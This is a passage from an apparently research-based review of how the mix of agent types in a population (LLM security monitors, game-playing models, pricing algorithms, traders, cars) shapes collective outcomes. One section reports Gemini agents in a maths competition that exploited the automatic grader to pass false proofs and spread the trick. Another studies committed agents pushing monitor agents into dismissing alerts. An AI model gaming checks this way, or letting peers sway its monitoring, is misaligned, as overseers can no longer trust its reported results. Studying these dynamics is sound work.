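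The forecast starts from a response curve, g(d), which gives the average probability that an agent dismisses an alert when it remembers d dismissals among its last five partners. Magistrali and Shani calculated the curve from every decision made by an agent with a full memory in 12 runs without committed agents. For one alert about a data backup, g(0) through g(5) were 0.21, 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.49 and 0.66. An agent that remembered five dismissals was about three times as likely to dismiss the alert as one that remembered none.

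Next comes a mixing formula for how often ordinary agents meet a dismissal. If there are N agents, k of them are committed, and the ordinary ones dismiss with probability m, then an ordinary agent's partner dismisses with probability

φ = [(N − k − 1)m + k]/(N − 1).

The −1 is there because agents can't be their own partners. Treating the five remembered partners as independent draws, the chance of remembering d dismissals follows the binomial formula, and the average response is

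F(m; k) = Σ_{d=0}^{5} C(5,d) φ^d (1 − φ)^{5−d} g(d).

The forecast is the fixed point, where F(m; k) = m. At that rate, the ordinary agents' dismissals produce memories that lead them to keep dismissing at the same rate. For the backup alert, the ordinary agents start with a dismissal rate of about 0.25. With six committed agents among the 12, φ rises to 0.66, and the formula gives a new dismissal rate of 0.41. Putting 0.41 back into the formula gives 0.46, and repeating this step brings the rate to about 0.48, where it settles.

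For their main test, Magistrali and Shani used a similar alert, which ordinary populations dismissed with a probability of about 0.54. They fixed their forecasts before running the populations with 2, 4 and 5 committed agents:

| Committed agents among 12 | Forecast for the ordinary agents | Measured average, four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

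These forecasts used a slightly cruder mixing formula that counted each agent as one of its own possible partners. Correcting this changes the forecasts by at most about 0.01.

The match is close, but the test was easy to pass. The forecast had to be within 0.05 of the measured value in at least two of the three cases, and a constant guess of 0.65 would have been that close in all three. Comparing the method with other forecasts based on the same records is more useful. The full method had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.017 for a straight line fitted to the response curve and 0.110 for a forecast that assumed newcomers have no effect. The response curve therefore contained useful information about the newcomers' effect.

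Part of the accuracy was luck. Magistrali and Shani later found that two errors had partly cancelled out in these three cases. Agents dismissed somewhat more often than g(d) predicted for a given memory, but they remembered fewer dismissals than the binomial formula implied. In ten further tests with up to 48 agents, every forecast was within 0.05, but all were too high and the straight-line version did better.

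### What an isolated agent does not reveal

The researchers also tried to build the forecast without observing a population, by showing a single agent invented histories and recording its responses. For the main alert, this method overestimated the average dismissal rate of an ordinary population by 0.18. That error is larger than the measured effect of five committed agents, which was about 0.15.

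Isolated judgements also failed to predict which of the two backup alerts populations would dismiss more often. The alerts differ only in whether a minor log entry is missing or late, and neither has a clearly correct answer. An agent deciding alone, with no history, dismissed the first with probability 0.39 and the second with probability 0.34, while populations dismissed them at rates of about 0.26 and 0.54.

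Newcomers had much less influence in another scenario, where the instructions explicitly forbade dismissing an alert if a required record was missing. With six committed agents among the 12, the others dismissed it about 1 per cent of the time, the same as without them. When the committed agents also gave a fixed, persuasive reason for each dismissal, the rate rose to 4.9 per cent. The forecast from the ordinary records was about 1 per cent, because a curve based on counting dismissals can't account for how persuasive the reasons are. The forecast still passed the test because it was off by only 0.039, within the tolerance of 0.05. That tolerance is far too loose for a rare and serious mistake, since the true rate was nearly five times the forecast.

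Ordinary agents responded less to newcomers when they could read one another's reasons, but they also dismissed alerts more often before the newcomers arrived. In six matched runs with the main alert, six committed agents raised the dismissal rate from 56 to 70 per cent when reasons were hidden, and from 62 to 65 per cent when they were visible. Whether visible reasons are safer depends on which measure matters. Both the increase and the final rate are lower with visible reasons, but a population that already dismisses 62 per cent of alerts needs a smaller increase to cross a fixed limit.

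All the population results came from one small model. Magistrali and Shani also examined models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but on most alerts those models gave almost the same answer every time. With so little variation, the researchers could not estimate a useful response curve or run the population tests. The other models may respond to newcomers on tasks they find harder to judge.

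### Why one population recovered and another did not

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, a temporary change in the mix had a lasting effect, but Magistrali and Shani found that populations returned to about their earlier average. They introduced six committed agents for either 5 or 30 rounds and then replaced them with ordinary ones. After 30 more rounds, the dismissal rate was 0.53 in both cases, close to its level before the newcomers arrived.

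Recovery didn't depend only on fresh agents with empty memories, though they would make it easier. In another test, the researchers turned the committed agents into ordinary ones that kept their memories of the previous period, and the average still returned to 0.55. When they removed the six committed agents instead, the remaining agents averaged 0.54 at the end. However, all four of these smaller groups later had at least three consecutive rounds in which at least five of the six agents dismissed the alert. These episodes don't necessarily indicate a second stable state. If six agents each dismiss independently with probability 0.53, at least five will dismiss in about 14 per cent of rounds.

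The difference in recovery is to be expected, because one response curve is steeper than the other. A population can have two stable states only if the slope of the group's response is above 1 somewhere, meaning that a small change in what agents see produces a larger change in what they do. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the steepest slope is β, which was well above 1 for many models. In Magistrali and Shani's formula, raising the dismissal rate by one percentage point adds at most 0.05 dismissals to an agent's five remembered interactions. Each extra dismissal raises the probability of dismissing by at most 0.18, so the group's response rises by at most about 0.9 points (the precise limit on the slope is 0.904). Because the slope is always below 1, any two starting rates move closer together each time the formula is applied, and the population has only one stable state.

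This conclusion is less certain than the figure suggests. The 95 per cent interval for the limit runs from 0.783 to 1.021, so the data don't quite rule out a slope above 1. The highest part of the response curve, which determines the limit, is based on only 185 decisions, because ordinary agents seldom remember five dismissals. But the limit describes the worst case. The estimated slope at the ordinary population's fixed point is 0.47, so a small disturbance there would shrink by about half with each repetition of the formula.

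Several differences between the experiments could have made one curve steeper than the other. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw the opinions of the entire group and had no memory, so only the other agents' current opinions could sustain the change. Magistrali and Shani's agents saw only the choices of recent partners. They took part in about two interactions per round, so they forgot the committed agents within a few rounds.

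A short memory doesn't by itself prevent two stable states. If agents always followed the majority of their five remembered partners, the slope would reach 1.9. The letter game described earlier used the same memory length and points as the security task, and its conventions lasted. But the choice between Q and M is arbitrary, while a security alert contains evidence that an agent can weigh against its partners' choices. This may be why the security monitors' response was less steep, although they also ran on a much smaller model than most of the letter players.

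Another possible cause is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. It was 0.7 in the security task and 0.2 in the opinion experiment. Magistrali and Shani calculate that their limit on the slope would rise to 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.2. A limit above 1 would allow a second stable state but wouldn't prove that one exists, and they ran no populations at those settings. De Marzo and colleagues found little change in their curves between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5.

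To know whether a population will recover, an operator therefore needs the response curve for its own agents and task, including conditions that rarely occur in ordinary operation. Magistrali and Shani had little data on such conditions for their first backup alert, with only 11 recorded decisions by agents that remembered five dismissals. They forecast a dismissal rate of 0.48 for the last three of 30 rounds with six committed agents present, but the measured rate was 0.60.

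## What makes the mix change once agents are deployed?

In the experiments on tipping points, researchers decided which agents joined a population and when they left. Nobody controls the mix this way once agents are in wide use. Companies replace one model with another, and users copy whatever seems to work for their peers. Agents that start out alike can also come to behave differently.

### Replacing one model with another

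*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, measure co-operation. The share of co-operative moves ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated with a partner or reasoned about an opponent's choices, so testing those skills would do little to reveal that a new model co-operates less than the one it replaces.

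Newer models were sometimes more co-operative than older ones and sometimes less:

| Model line | Co-operation rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

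Affonso describes a fall from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations of OpenAI models, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Among the Mini models alone, the rate fell to 6.3 per cent. The rate for OpenAI's larger models fell and then largely recovered. In Google's Flash line it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent, but the Pro line showed no similar rise. A buyer could not have predicted the next model's behaviour from the trend in earlier ones. The figures for the larger models are also less precise, because Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

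Replacing one model can change how the others behave. Claude Haiku 4.5 co-operated 68.5 per cent of the time after its partner had co-operated, and 5.1 per cent after its partner had defected. With a partner that co-operates half the time, as GPT-4o Mini did, Haiku should co-operate in about 37 per cent of rounds. If the partner's owner upgrades to GPT-5 Mini, which co-operates 6.3 per cent of the time, Haiku's rate should fall to about 9 per cent, even though Haiku itself is unchanged. These estimates are rough because each model also reacts to the other.

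The same dependence complicates Affonso's ranking. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played against each other. Opponents had co-operated in 72 per cent of the recorded rounds before Claude Opus 4.6's moves, but in only 50 per cent of those before Haiku's. If Haiku had met co-operation as often as Opus did, its own co-operation rate would have been about 51 per cent instead of 37. The difference in opponents may therefore explain nearly half of the gap between the two models' co-operation rates, though an agent that co-operates also draws more co-operation from opponents that reciprocate.

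### How quickly do users switch?

A new model's effect on a population depends on how many users adopt it. Some of the best public evidence of adoption comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed the service's traffic up to November 2025, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. The models of one newcomer, MiniMax, went from no traffic to a substantial amount within a quarter.

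Later estimates put the Chinese labs' share of OpenRouter's traffic above half. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports this for April 2026, counting only the largest vendors, and *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), by the market research firm Sacra, reports it for June. Sacra also puts the share at about 2 per cent in mid-2025. That looks too low compared with Aubakirova and colleagues' data, so the share probably rose less steeply than Sacra's figures imply.

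Benchmark rankings are a poor substitute for usage data. According to Sacra, DeepSeek had the most traffic of the Chinese labs in June 2026, with its V4 Flash model. But on OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen3.8 Max shared first place on a benchmark index in September.

Even token shares don't measure the mix x. If two types have equal numbers of agents but one uses three times as many tokens, that type accounts for 75 per cent of the tokens and 50 per cent of the agents. OpenRouter's totals also don't show which agents meet in a given marketplace. An operator who wants to know x has to count the agents in its own system by model, version and instruction.

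### How a strategy spreads by earning more

Users may switch models for reasons unrelated to how agents treat one another, such as price. But if users copy the agents that earn the most, the rules of the interaction help determine which types of agent spread. A strategy *invades* a population if it earns more than the established strategies while it is still rare.

In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which no rare alternative can invade. Let E(s, t) be the payoff to strategy s when it plays against strategy t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative t, one of two conditions holds:

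- E(s, s) > E(t, s), so residents do better against residents than the newcomer does.
- E(s, s) = E(t, s) and E(s, t) > E(t, t), so the newcomer does equally well against residents, but residents do better against the newcomer than it does against itself.

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma of ten rounds. In each round, two co-operators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a co-operator earns 5, and the co-operator earns nothing. *Reciprocators* co-operate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Unconditional co-operators always co-operate, and defectors never do. These are the total payoffs to the strategy in each row:

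| | Against a reciprocator | Against an unconditional co-operator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional co-operator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Defector | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A rare defector among reciprocators earns 14 per game while they earn 30, so it can't invade. An unconditional co-operator earns 30, the same as everyone else, and behaves exactly as the reciprocators do. Neither condition for stability holds against it, so its share can rise by chance. Once unconditional co-operators have a share y of the population, a rare defector earns

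50y + 14(1 − y),

which is more than 30 when y is above 16/36, or about 44 per cent. Van Veelen and colleagues described such sequences in 2012 as *indirect invasions*, because a harmless type spreads first and opens the way for a harmful one.

A tester who only observed the agents' behaviour would see perfect co-operation whether y was 10 or 60 per cent. To tell the two populations apart, the tester would have to introduce a defector and see how the residents respond.

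The outcome after defectors arrive depends on how many reciprocators are left. In a simple model of selection called the replicator equation, each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. If a population starts with 60 per cent unconditional co-operators, 39 per cent reciprocators and 1 per cent defectors, the model shows the defectors rising to about 23 per cent. By then there are fewer unconditional co-operators to exploit, and the reciprocators drive the defectors out. The population ends with about three reciprocators for every unconditional co-operator, and everybody co-operates again. Tests before and after the defectors' rise and fall would both show perfect co-operation. If unconditional co-operators start above about 88 per cent, the defectors take over permanently.

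Reciprocators have another weakness if players know which round is the last. A player that reciprocates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against a reciprocator, instead of the reciprocator's usual 30. Some language models seem to play this way. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro co-operated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 co-operated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. Users who copied the highest earners would tend to spread defection in the last round.

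Co-operation can nevertheless persist for long periods. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports simulations with populations of 100 to 1,000, in which agents sometimes switch to a random new strategy. When the population was large and selection was strong, co-operation was almost complete over a broad range of switching rates. Those agents interacted in pairs, though, and results can be very different when many agents share one resource.

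### When users copy successful users

Willis and colleagues held the mix fixed within each run of their sweep, but in another experiment they let imitation change it. They simulated 512 users, each with an agent based on one of three models and on either a Collective or a Selfish instruction. In each generation, the agents played four games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with one randomly chosen peer and copied the peer's model and instruction with probability

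p = 1/(1 + e^(−(π_peer − π_own))),

where π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Each user's model and instruction also had a 0.25 per cent chance per generation of changing at random. Users who changed either one drew a new strategy from the matching set, because people may know which model a friend uses without knowing the program it follows.

The formula makes selection gentle. Users copy a peer with the same payoff half the time, and a peer with a payoff 0.1 higher 52.5 per cent of the time. Even so, if chance and random changes played no part, a choice with a constant advantage of 0.1 would spread from 1 to 99 per cent of users in about 180 generations. The simulations ran for 2,000. Over the last 100 generations, the averages were:

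| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective Risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common Pool Resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare here is the welfare efficiency from the sweep, as a percentage. The large groups' 23 per cent in the Collective Risk Dilemma is about what a group of 64 would score if everyone free-rode. With no contributors, the total per round is 64, which is 24 per cent of the way from the worst total of 33 to the best of 160. The worst total occurs when the group narrowly misses the threshold, because the members who contributed lose their contributions without preventing the loss.

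Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective users survive in small groups because some groups consist entirely of Collective agents and earn more than the rest. With 40 per cent Collective users, about one in 39 groups of four would be all Collective, but a group of 64 almost never would. Luck may not be the whole explanation, because the results hardly changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should have averaged out much of the luck. Another possible reason is that each agent in a group of four is one of only three opponents that the others see, so one contribution can prompt others, whereas in a group of 64 it is one of 63.

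The share of Collective users is not a reliable measure of welfare. Stronger selection generally reduced that share, but it raised welfare in the Common Pool Resource game with groups of four, because it favoured Gemini, which does well at that game in small groups under either instruction.

The experiment assumes that users learn what their peers earn, and it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. It therefore shows where imitation leads, but not how soon a real population would get there. The direction is still worrying, because each user has a reason to copy a more successful peer even when the total is falling, and even if no user wants it to fall.

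### Strategies that compete over generations

Studies of two-player games are more encouraging. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write strategies with three attitudes (Aggressive, Cooperative and Neutral) for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs per round as above. Twelve agents then competed in a *Moran process*. At each step, one agent reproduces and its copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. A run ends when all 12 agents have the same attitude.

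Some runs began with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight Aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. In half the conditions, every move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping by mistake. The table shows how often Aggressive strategies took over in 500 runs, using the basic instruction. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over in proportion to its starting share, as in the first row:

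| | 4 of 12 Aggressive, no mistakes | 4 of 12 Aggressive, mistakes | 8 of 12 Aggressive, no mistakes | 8 of 12 Aggressive, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without mistakes, the other attitudes usually won even when Aggressive agents started with a two-thirds majority. With both an Aggressive majority and mistakes, most models did only slightly better than chance. Mistakes probably do so much damage because a reciprocator punishes an accidental defection and its partner may then retaliate.

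The differences between models partly reflect how much each one loses by being aggressive. Two Cooperative strategies playing each other earned about 3 each per round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Aggressive strategies earned 2.40 against its Cooperative ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini's earned only 1.08.

The instructions also had a large effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies before they competed, Aggressive takeovers in error-free populations with an Aggressive majority rose from 12 to 59 per cent. Switching between any two of the four models under the basic instruction would have made less difference. Refinement seems to have helped Claude write aggressive strategies that its co-operative ones could no longer punish effectively.

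Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that Cooperative was the most common winner in ten of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, in runs that started with equal numbers of each type and had no mistakes. That count could easily change, because Cooperative and Neutral strategies almost always co-operate with each other, and chance largely decides which of them wins. With Claude's basic strategies, Neutral led by four runs in 500. The rate of Aggressive takeovers is a better measure of safety.

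In this study, each developer's model turned its own written strategies into code, so poor coding could look like a poor strategy. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test with models from four Chinese labs, but used GPT-5.4 Mini to write all the code. When each type of strategy started in equal numbers and agents made no mistakes, Aggressive strategies took over in as few as 1 per cent of runs (Qwen3-Max) and as many as 9 per cent (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The average was 5 per cent, the same as for the four Western models, so a model's lab is more informative than its country.

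These results seem to conflict with the collapse that Willis and colleagues found. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection method or the population size explains the difference. The number of players in each game is another likely cause. A reciprocator in a two-player game punishes the partner who defected, but withholding a contribution in the anonymous group games hurts co-operators as well as defectors.

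The Moran runs also stop once one attitude has taken over, so no aggressor can arrive afterwards. In Willis and colleagues' experiment, random changes keep introducing new aggressors. A population that ends up fully co-operative in a Moran run might still be open to an indirect invasion later.

A change over generations may also have nothing to do with payoffs. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donation game over ten generations. The top half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Co-operation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. But if Claude tends to write a slightly more generous strategy whenever it receives advice, co-operation would rise even with randomly chosen survivors. To separate this effect from selection, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* adds a condition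 without selection to its own experiment.

### Different types from one model

The mix can change even if no user switches models. Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, that Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents could post on a public board and send each other private messages, and the system added every accepted solution to a shared library.

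After 57 minutes, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to make the automatic grader accept a false proof. Its method spread through the library and later through messages. Within another 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the false method |
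| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it, and warned others or reported it |
| Unaware | 62% | Did not know about it |

By the definition used here, the population had gone from one type of agent to several. An inventory of models would not have shown this change, because all 100 agents were still copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test that ended after 50 minutes would also have missed it, because no agent had used the method by then.

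The rules of the competition rewarded cheating. A problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted a solution, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to one that cheated with a fraction of the effort. Clark reports that some agents began cheating after repeatedly losing problems this way. Others saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. The spread of cheating resembles the spread of Selfish instructions among Willis and colleagues' users, but here the agents changed their own behavior, and they did so within half an hour.

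The 24 whistleblowers outnumbered the 14 cheats but could not stop them. Nobody was monitoring the channel for reporting problems, and agents could not remove a false proof or penalise its author. Players in the naming games had to match a partner to earn anything, but here a single agent could take a problem from everyone else without anybody's agreement, so an honest majority offered little protection.

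These shares may not carry over to other systems, because they come from one run and any differences in the agents' instructions could have contributed to the split. The 62 "unaware" agents had not learned of the method when the problems ran out, and some might have cheated if they had. Of the 38 agents that did know, 14 cheated, or 37 per cent. If the other 62 had also known and cheated at the same rate, there would have been about 37 cheats instead of 14.

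## What has happened in real markets, on roads and in deployed AI systems?

In the mathematics competition, the researchers knew which model every agent ran on and could classify all 100 agents by their behavior. Evidence from markets and roads is usually less complete. Companies rarely disclose which pricing software they use, and researchers can't rerun real traffic with one car driven differently.

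### Petrol stations and pricing software

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority as it happens. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study the effects of pricing software that learns from data. This software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all the stations adopted it.

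Stations don't disclose whether they have adopted the software, so the researchers had to infer it. In a draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for the week in which each of three measures changed most sharply at each station: the number of price changes per day, their average size, and the time the station took to respond to a rival. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these sharp changes came within four weeks of each other. More than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, which fits the software's release. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain that the final version uses four measures, including responses to oil prices and local weather. It classifies about 20 per cent of stations as adopters, compared with 30 per cent in the draft.

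The draft gives the most detail on postcodes with exactly two stations:

| Stations that adopted | Number of markets | Average margin compared with no adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 780 | – |
| One | 390 | No change |
| Both | About 100 | 3.2 cents per litre higher, or about 38% |

The size of the increase is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors put it at 28 per cent. For markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov report almost 40 per cent, while MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30 per cent when it announced a talk by Ershov. In all these versions, margins rise when every station in a small market adopts.

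This pattern resembles the invented marketplace in the second section, where most of the harm came from pairs of risky agents. Suppose stations adopt at random and the effect in a market where both stations adopt stays at 38 per cent. When 20 per cent of stations have adopted, only 4 per cent of two-station markets contain two adopters, so the average margin across all such markets rises by about 1.5 per cent. A regulator who studied the software at that stage would see little cause for concern, and a straight-line forecast would predict an increase of 7.6 per cent if every station adopted, a fifth of the true 38 per cent.

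### Did the software cause the increase?

Adopters tended to be in denser areas and to face more competitors than other stations. A simple station-by-station comparison showed almost no effect of adoption on margins. The increase appeared when Assad and colleagues used an *instrument*, meaning something that influences whether a station adopts but should not affect its margins in any other way. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, which can influence a station's decision because a head office can subsidise or support new technology.

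This method would wrongly credit the software if head offices that supported it also raised prices across the brand for other reasons. But a general price rise of that kind would probably increase margins in markets with one adopter too, and those margins didn't change. (The average could hide a gain for the adopter and a loss for its rival, as the draft acknowledges.)

Stations without local competitors provide another check, because they should also benefit if the software raised margins by predicting demand better. The draft found no statistically significant change in their average margins, but its estimate was 0.3 cents with a standard error of 0.5, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the 0.9 cents found for stations with competitors. Clark and Ershov report that in the final version the effect was much stronger where stations had competitors.

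A station might also be mislabelled as an adopter because it was reacting to a rival that had adopted. This seems uncommon, because in 390 markets only one of the two stations changed its behaviour. The results were similar without the roughly 30 markets where both stations changed in the same month.

There is fairly good evidence that the combination of pricing methods in a market affects margins. But the data don't show which software each station used, so two adopters in the same market could have been using the same program or different ones. If competitors use the same program, it could pass information between them or coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software.

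Two further findings in the draft suggest that the programs learned not to compete. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station gains very little by cutting its price if its rival matches every cut at once.

### Simulated programs that learned to collude

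Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found similar behaviour in simulated markets. Their pricing programs used *Q-learning*. Each program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from charging price a when the previous period's prices were s. After every period, it updates the entry it has just used:

Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

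Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new set of prices, and the maximum is over all prices a′ the program could charge next. The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ determines how much future profits count. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it also tries random prices, less often over time.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the *profit gain*,

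Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the firms jointly charge the most profitable prices. With two firms, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the learning settings. Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could not exchange messages. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. When the researchers reduced δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. This is what one would expect if the prospect of later punishment was keeping prices high. The gain was also smaller with three or four firms, though still substantial.

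### When trained programs met new rivals

In those simulations, each program competed against the one it had trained with. Firms that train their software privately would release it among programs it had not trained with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated this by training pairs of Q-learning programs in identical markets with different random seeds. They then put one program from each of two pairs in a market together.

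During training, the programs reached an average profit gain of 0.70 to 0.87. When they faced unfamiliar rivals, the gain fell to about zero and stayed there while the programs' strategies remained fixed. Costs and demand were the same as in training, so the change of rivals must have caused the drop. In another test, the new rival also had different costs, and the gain fell by 72 per cent on average.

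Each pair of programs had developed its own conventions, like the self-play agents in the lever game. Two pairs might settle on the same high price but punish a price cut and return to high prices in quite different ways. A response that brought a program's training partner back to the high price could therefore leave a new rival at a low one.

Changing the mix of agents can thus remove a harm as well as create one. A regulator who tested these programs only with their training partners would greatly overestimate what buyers would pay. But when Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs keep learning, a fairly high level of collusion eventually returned.

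In markets with higher costs, programs that could observe only their own previous price also charged high prices when facing both old and new rivals. This restriction left them less room to develop conventions that worked only with a particular rival. Because these programs can't observe a rival's price cut, they can't punish it. Their high prices may therefore not be collusion as Calvano and colleagues define it, though buyers still pay them. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should look for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms before using them.

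German petrol stations probably did not learn in the same way as these programs. Eschenbaum and colleagues' programs needed an average of more than two million rounds to settle. In the German data, stations that began changing prices much more often made about nine changes a day. At that rate, two million changes would take about 600 years, but margins began to rise after one year. Calvano and colleagues note that their programs started raising prices long before they settled, but even a hundredth of the training would take the stations six years.

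Commercial software has some advantages over the simulated programs. According to Clark and Ershov, it begins by training on historical data. A supplier with many customers might also combine their records, or sell the same trained program to competing stations, so that each program would compete with a copy of itself instead of an unfamiliar one. The simulations show that learning programs can collude and that a change of partner can stop them, but they do not show how margins rose in Germany.

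### Trading strategies in a simulated market

Outsiders can seldom tell which traders in a financial market are following which strategy, so Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, built what they call a toy model of a market with one stock and one bond. All their findings described here come from simulation.

The model has three types of trader. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from its past dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders trade largely at random but are slightly more likely to buy when the stock is cheap. The mix, x, is each strategy's share of total wealth rather than its share of traders, because a fund with ten times as much money has about ten times the effect on prices.

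Scholl and colleagues first varied how wealth was split among the strategies, replenishing each strategy's wealth after every step to keep it constant. When noise traders held 42 per cent of total wealth, moving money from value investors to trend followers made both groups' returns more volatile. This is probably because value investors' trades tend to push the price back towards the stock's estimated worth, while trend followers' trades push it further in the direction it is already moving. Prices became unstable when trend followers held most of the wealth, but Scholl and colleagues consider such a split unrealistic, except perhaps in extreme market conditions.

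Trend followers also earned less on average as their share of wealth grew. A fund that tested a trend-following program while few others used one would therefore overestimate the program's returns and underestimate its risk, even if the program worked as designed.

The researchers then let each strategy's wealth grow or shrink with its profits. On average, the wealth shares moved towards a balance at which all three strategies earned about 2 per cent a year. In individual runs, however, the shares were often more than 20 per cent away from this balance after 200 simulated years.

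The market adjusts slowly because luck hides the differences between strategies. Investors often compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. If two strategies' annual Sharpe ratios differ by ΔS, the number of years needed to detect the difference at s standard deviations is roughly

τ = (s/ΔS)².

For a difference of 0.1 and the usual threshold of two standard deviations, this gives 400 years. Money can therefore stay in a less profitable strategy for generations. According to Scholl and colleagues, these slow, noisy shifts in wealth cause the model's bursts of volatility and its long periods when the stock's price differs from its underlying value.

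The sweep isolates the effect of the mix well within the model, because the strategies and total wealth stay the same while the shares change. It provides much weaker evidence about real markets. The researchers adjusted the noise traders' behaviour to produce a realistic overall level of volatility, so that match doesn't independently confirm the model's explanation. To test the explanation, researchers would need records of how much money follows each strategy in a real market, so they could check whether volatility rises when the trend followers' share does.

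### One automated car among 20 human drivers

Heavy traffic can develop stop-and-go waves without an accident or obstruction. One driver slows a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and a jam travels backwards along the road. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether a single car could prevent this. They put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track and told the drivers to follow the car in front and catch up if a gap opened.

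Waves appeared in every experiment. After at least 45 seconds of unsteady traffic, the researchers switched one car to a controller designed to hold a steady speed close to the average, slowing down only when the gap ahead became too short. A car driven this way brakes and accelerates less over the same distance, so the drivers behind it have fewer changes of speed to react to. The waves died down, fuel use fell by up to 40 per cent from its level during the waves, and up to 15 per cent more traffic passed around the track.

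In one of the three experiments, a trained human driver took the computer's place and followed the steady-speed strategy, and the waves still subsided. The effect therefore came from how the car was driven and did not require a computer.

The experiments isolate the mix well because the road and the other drivers stayed the same and only one car's behaviour changed. But the steady driving always came after the waves, so the other drivers may also have improved with practice during the seven to ten minutes of each experiment. They were also driving in a single lane and were told not to overtake. On an ordinary road, other drivers are tempted to cut into the gap in front of a steady car.

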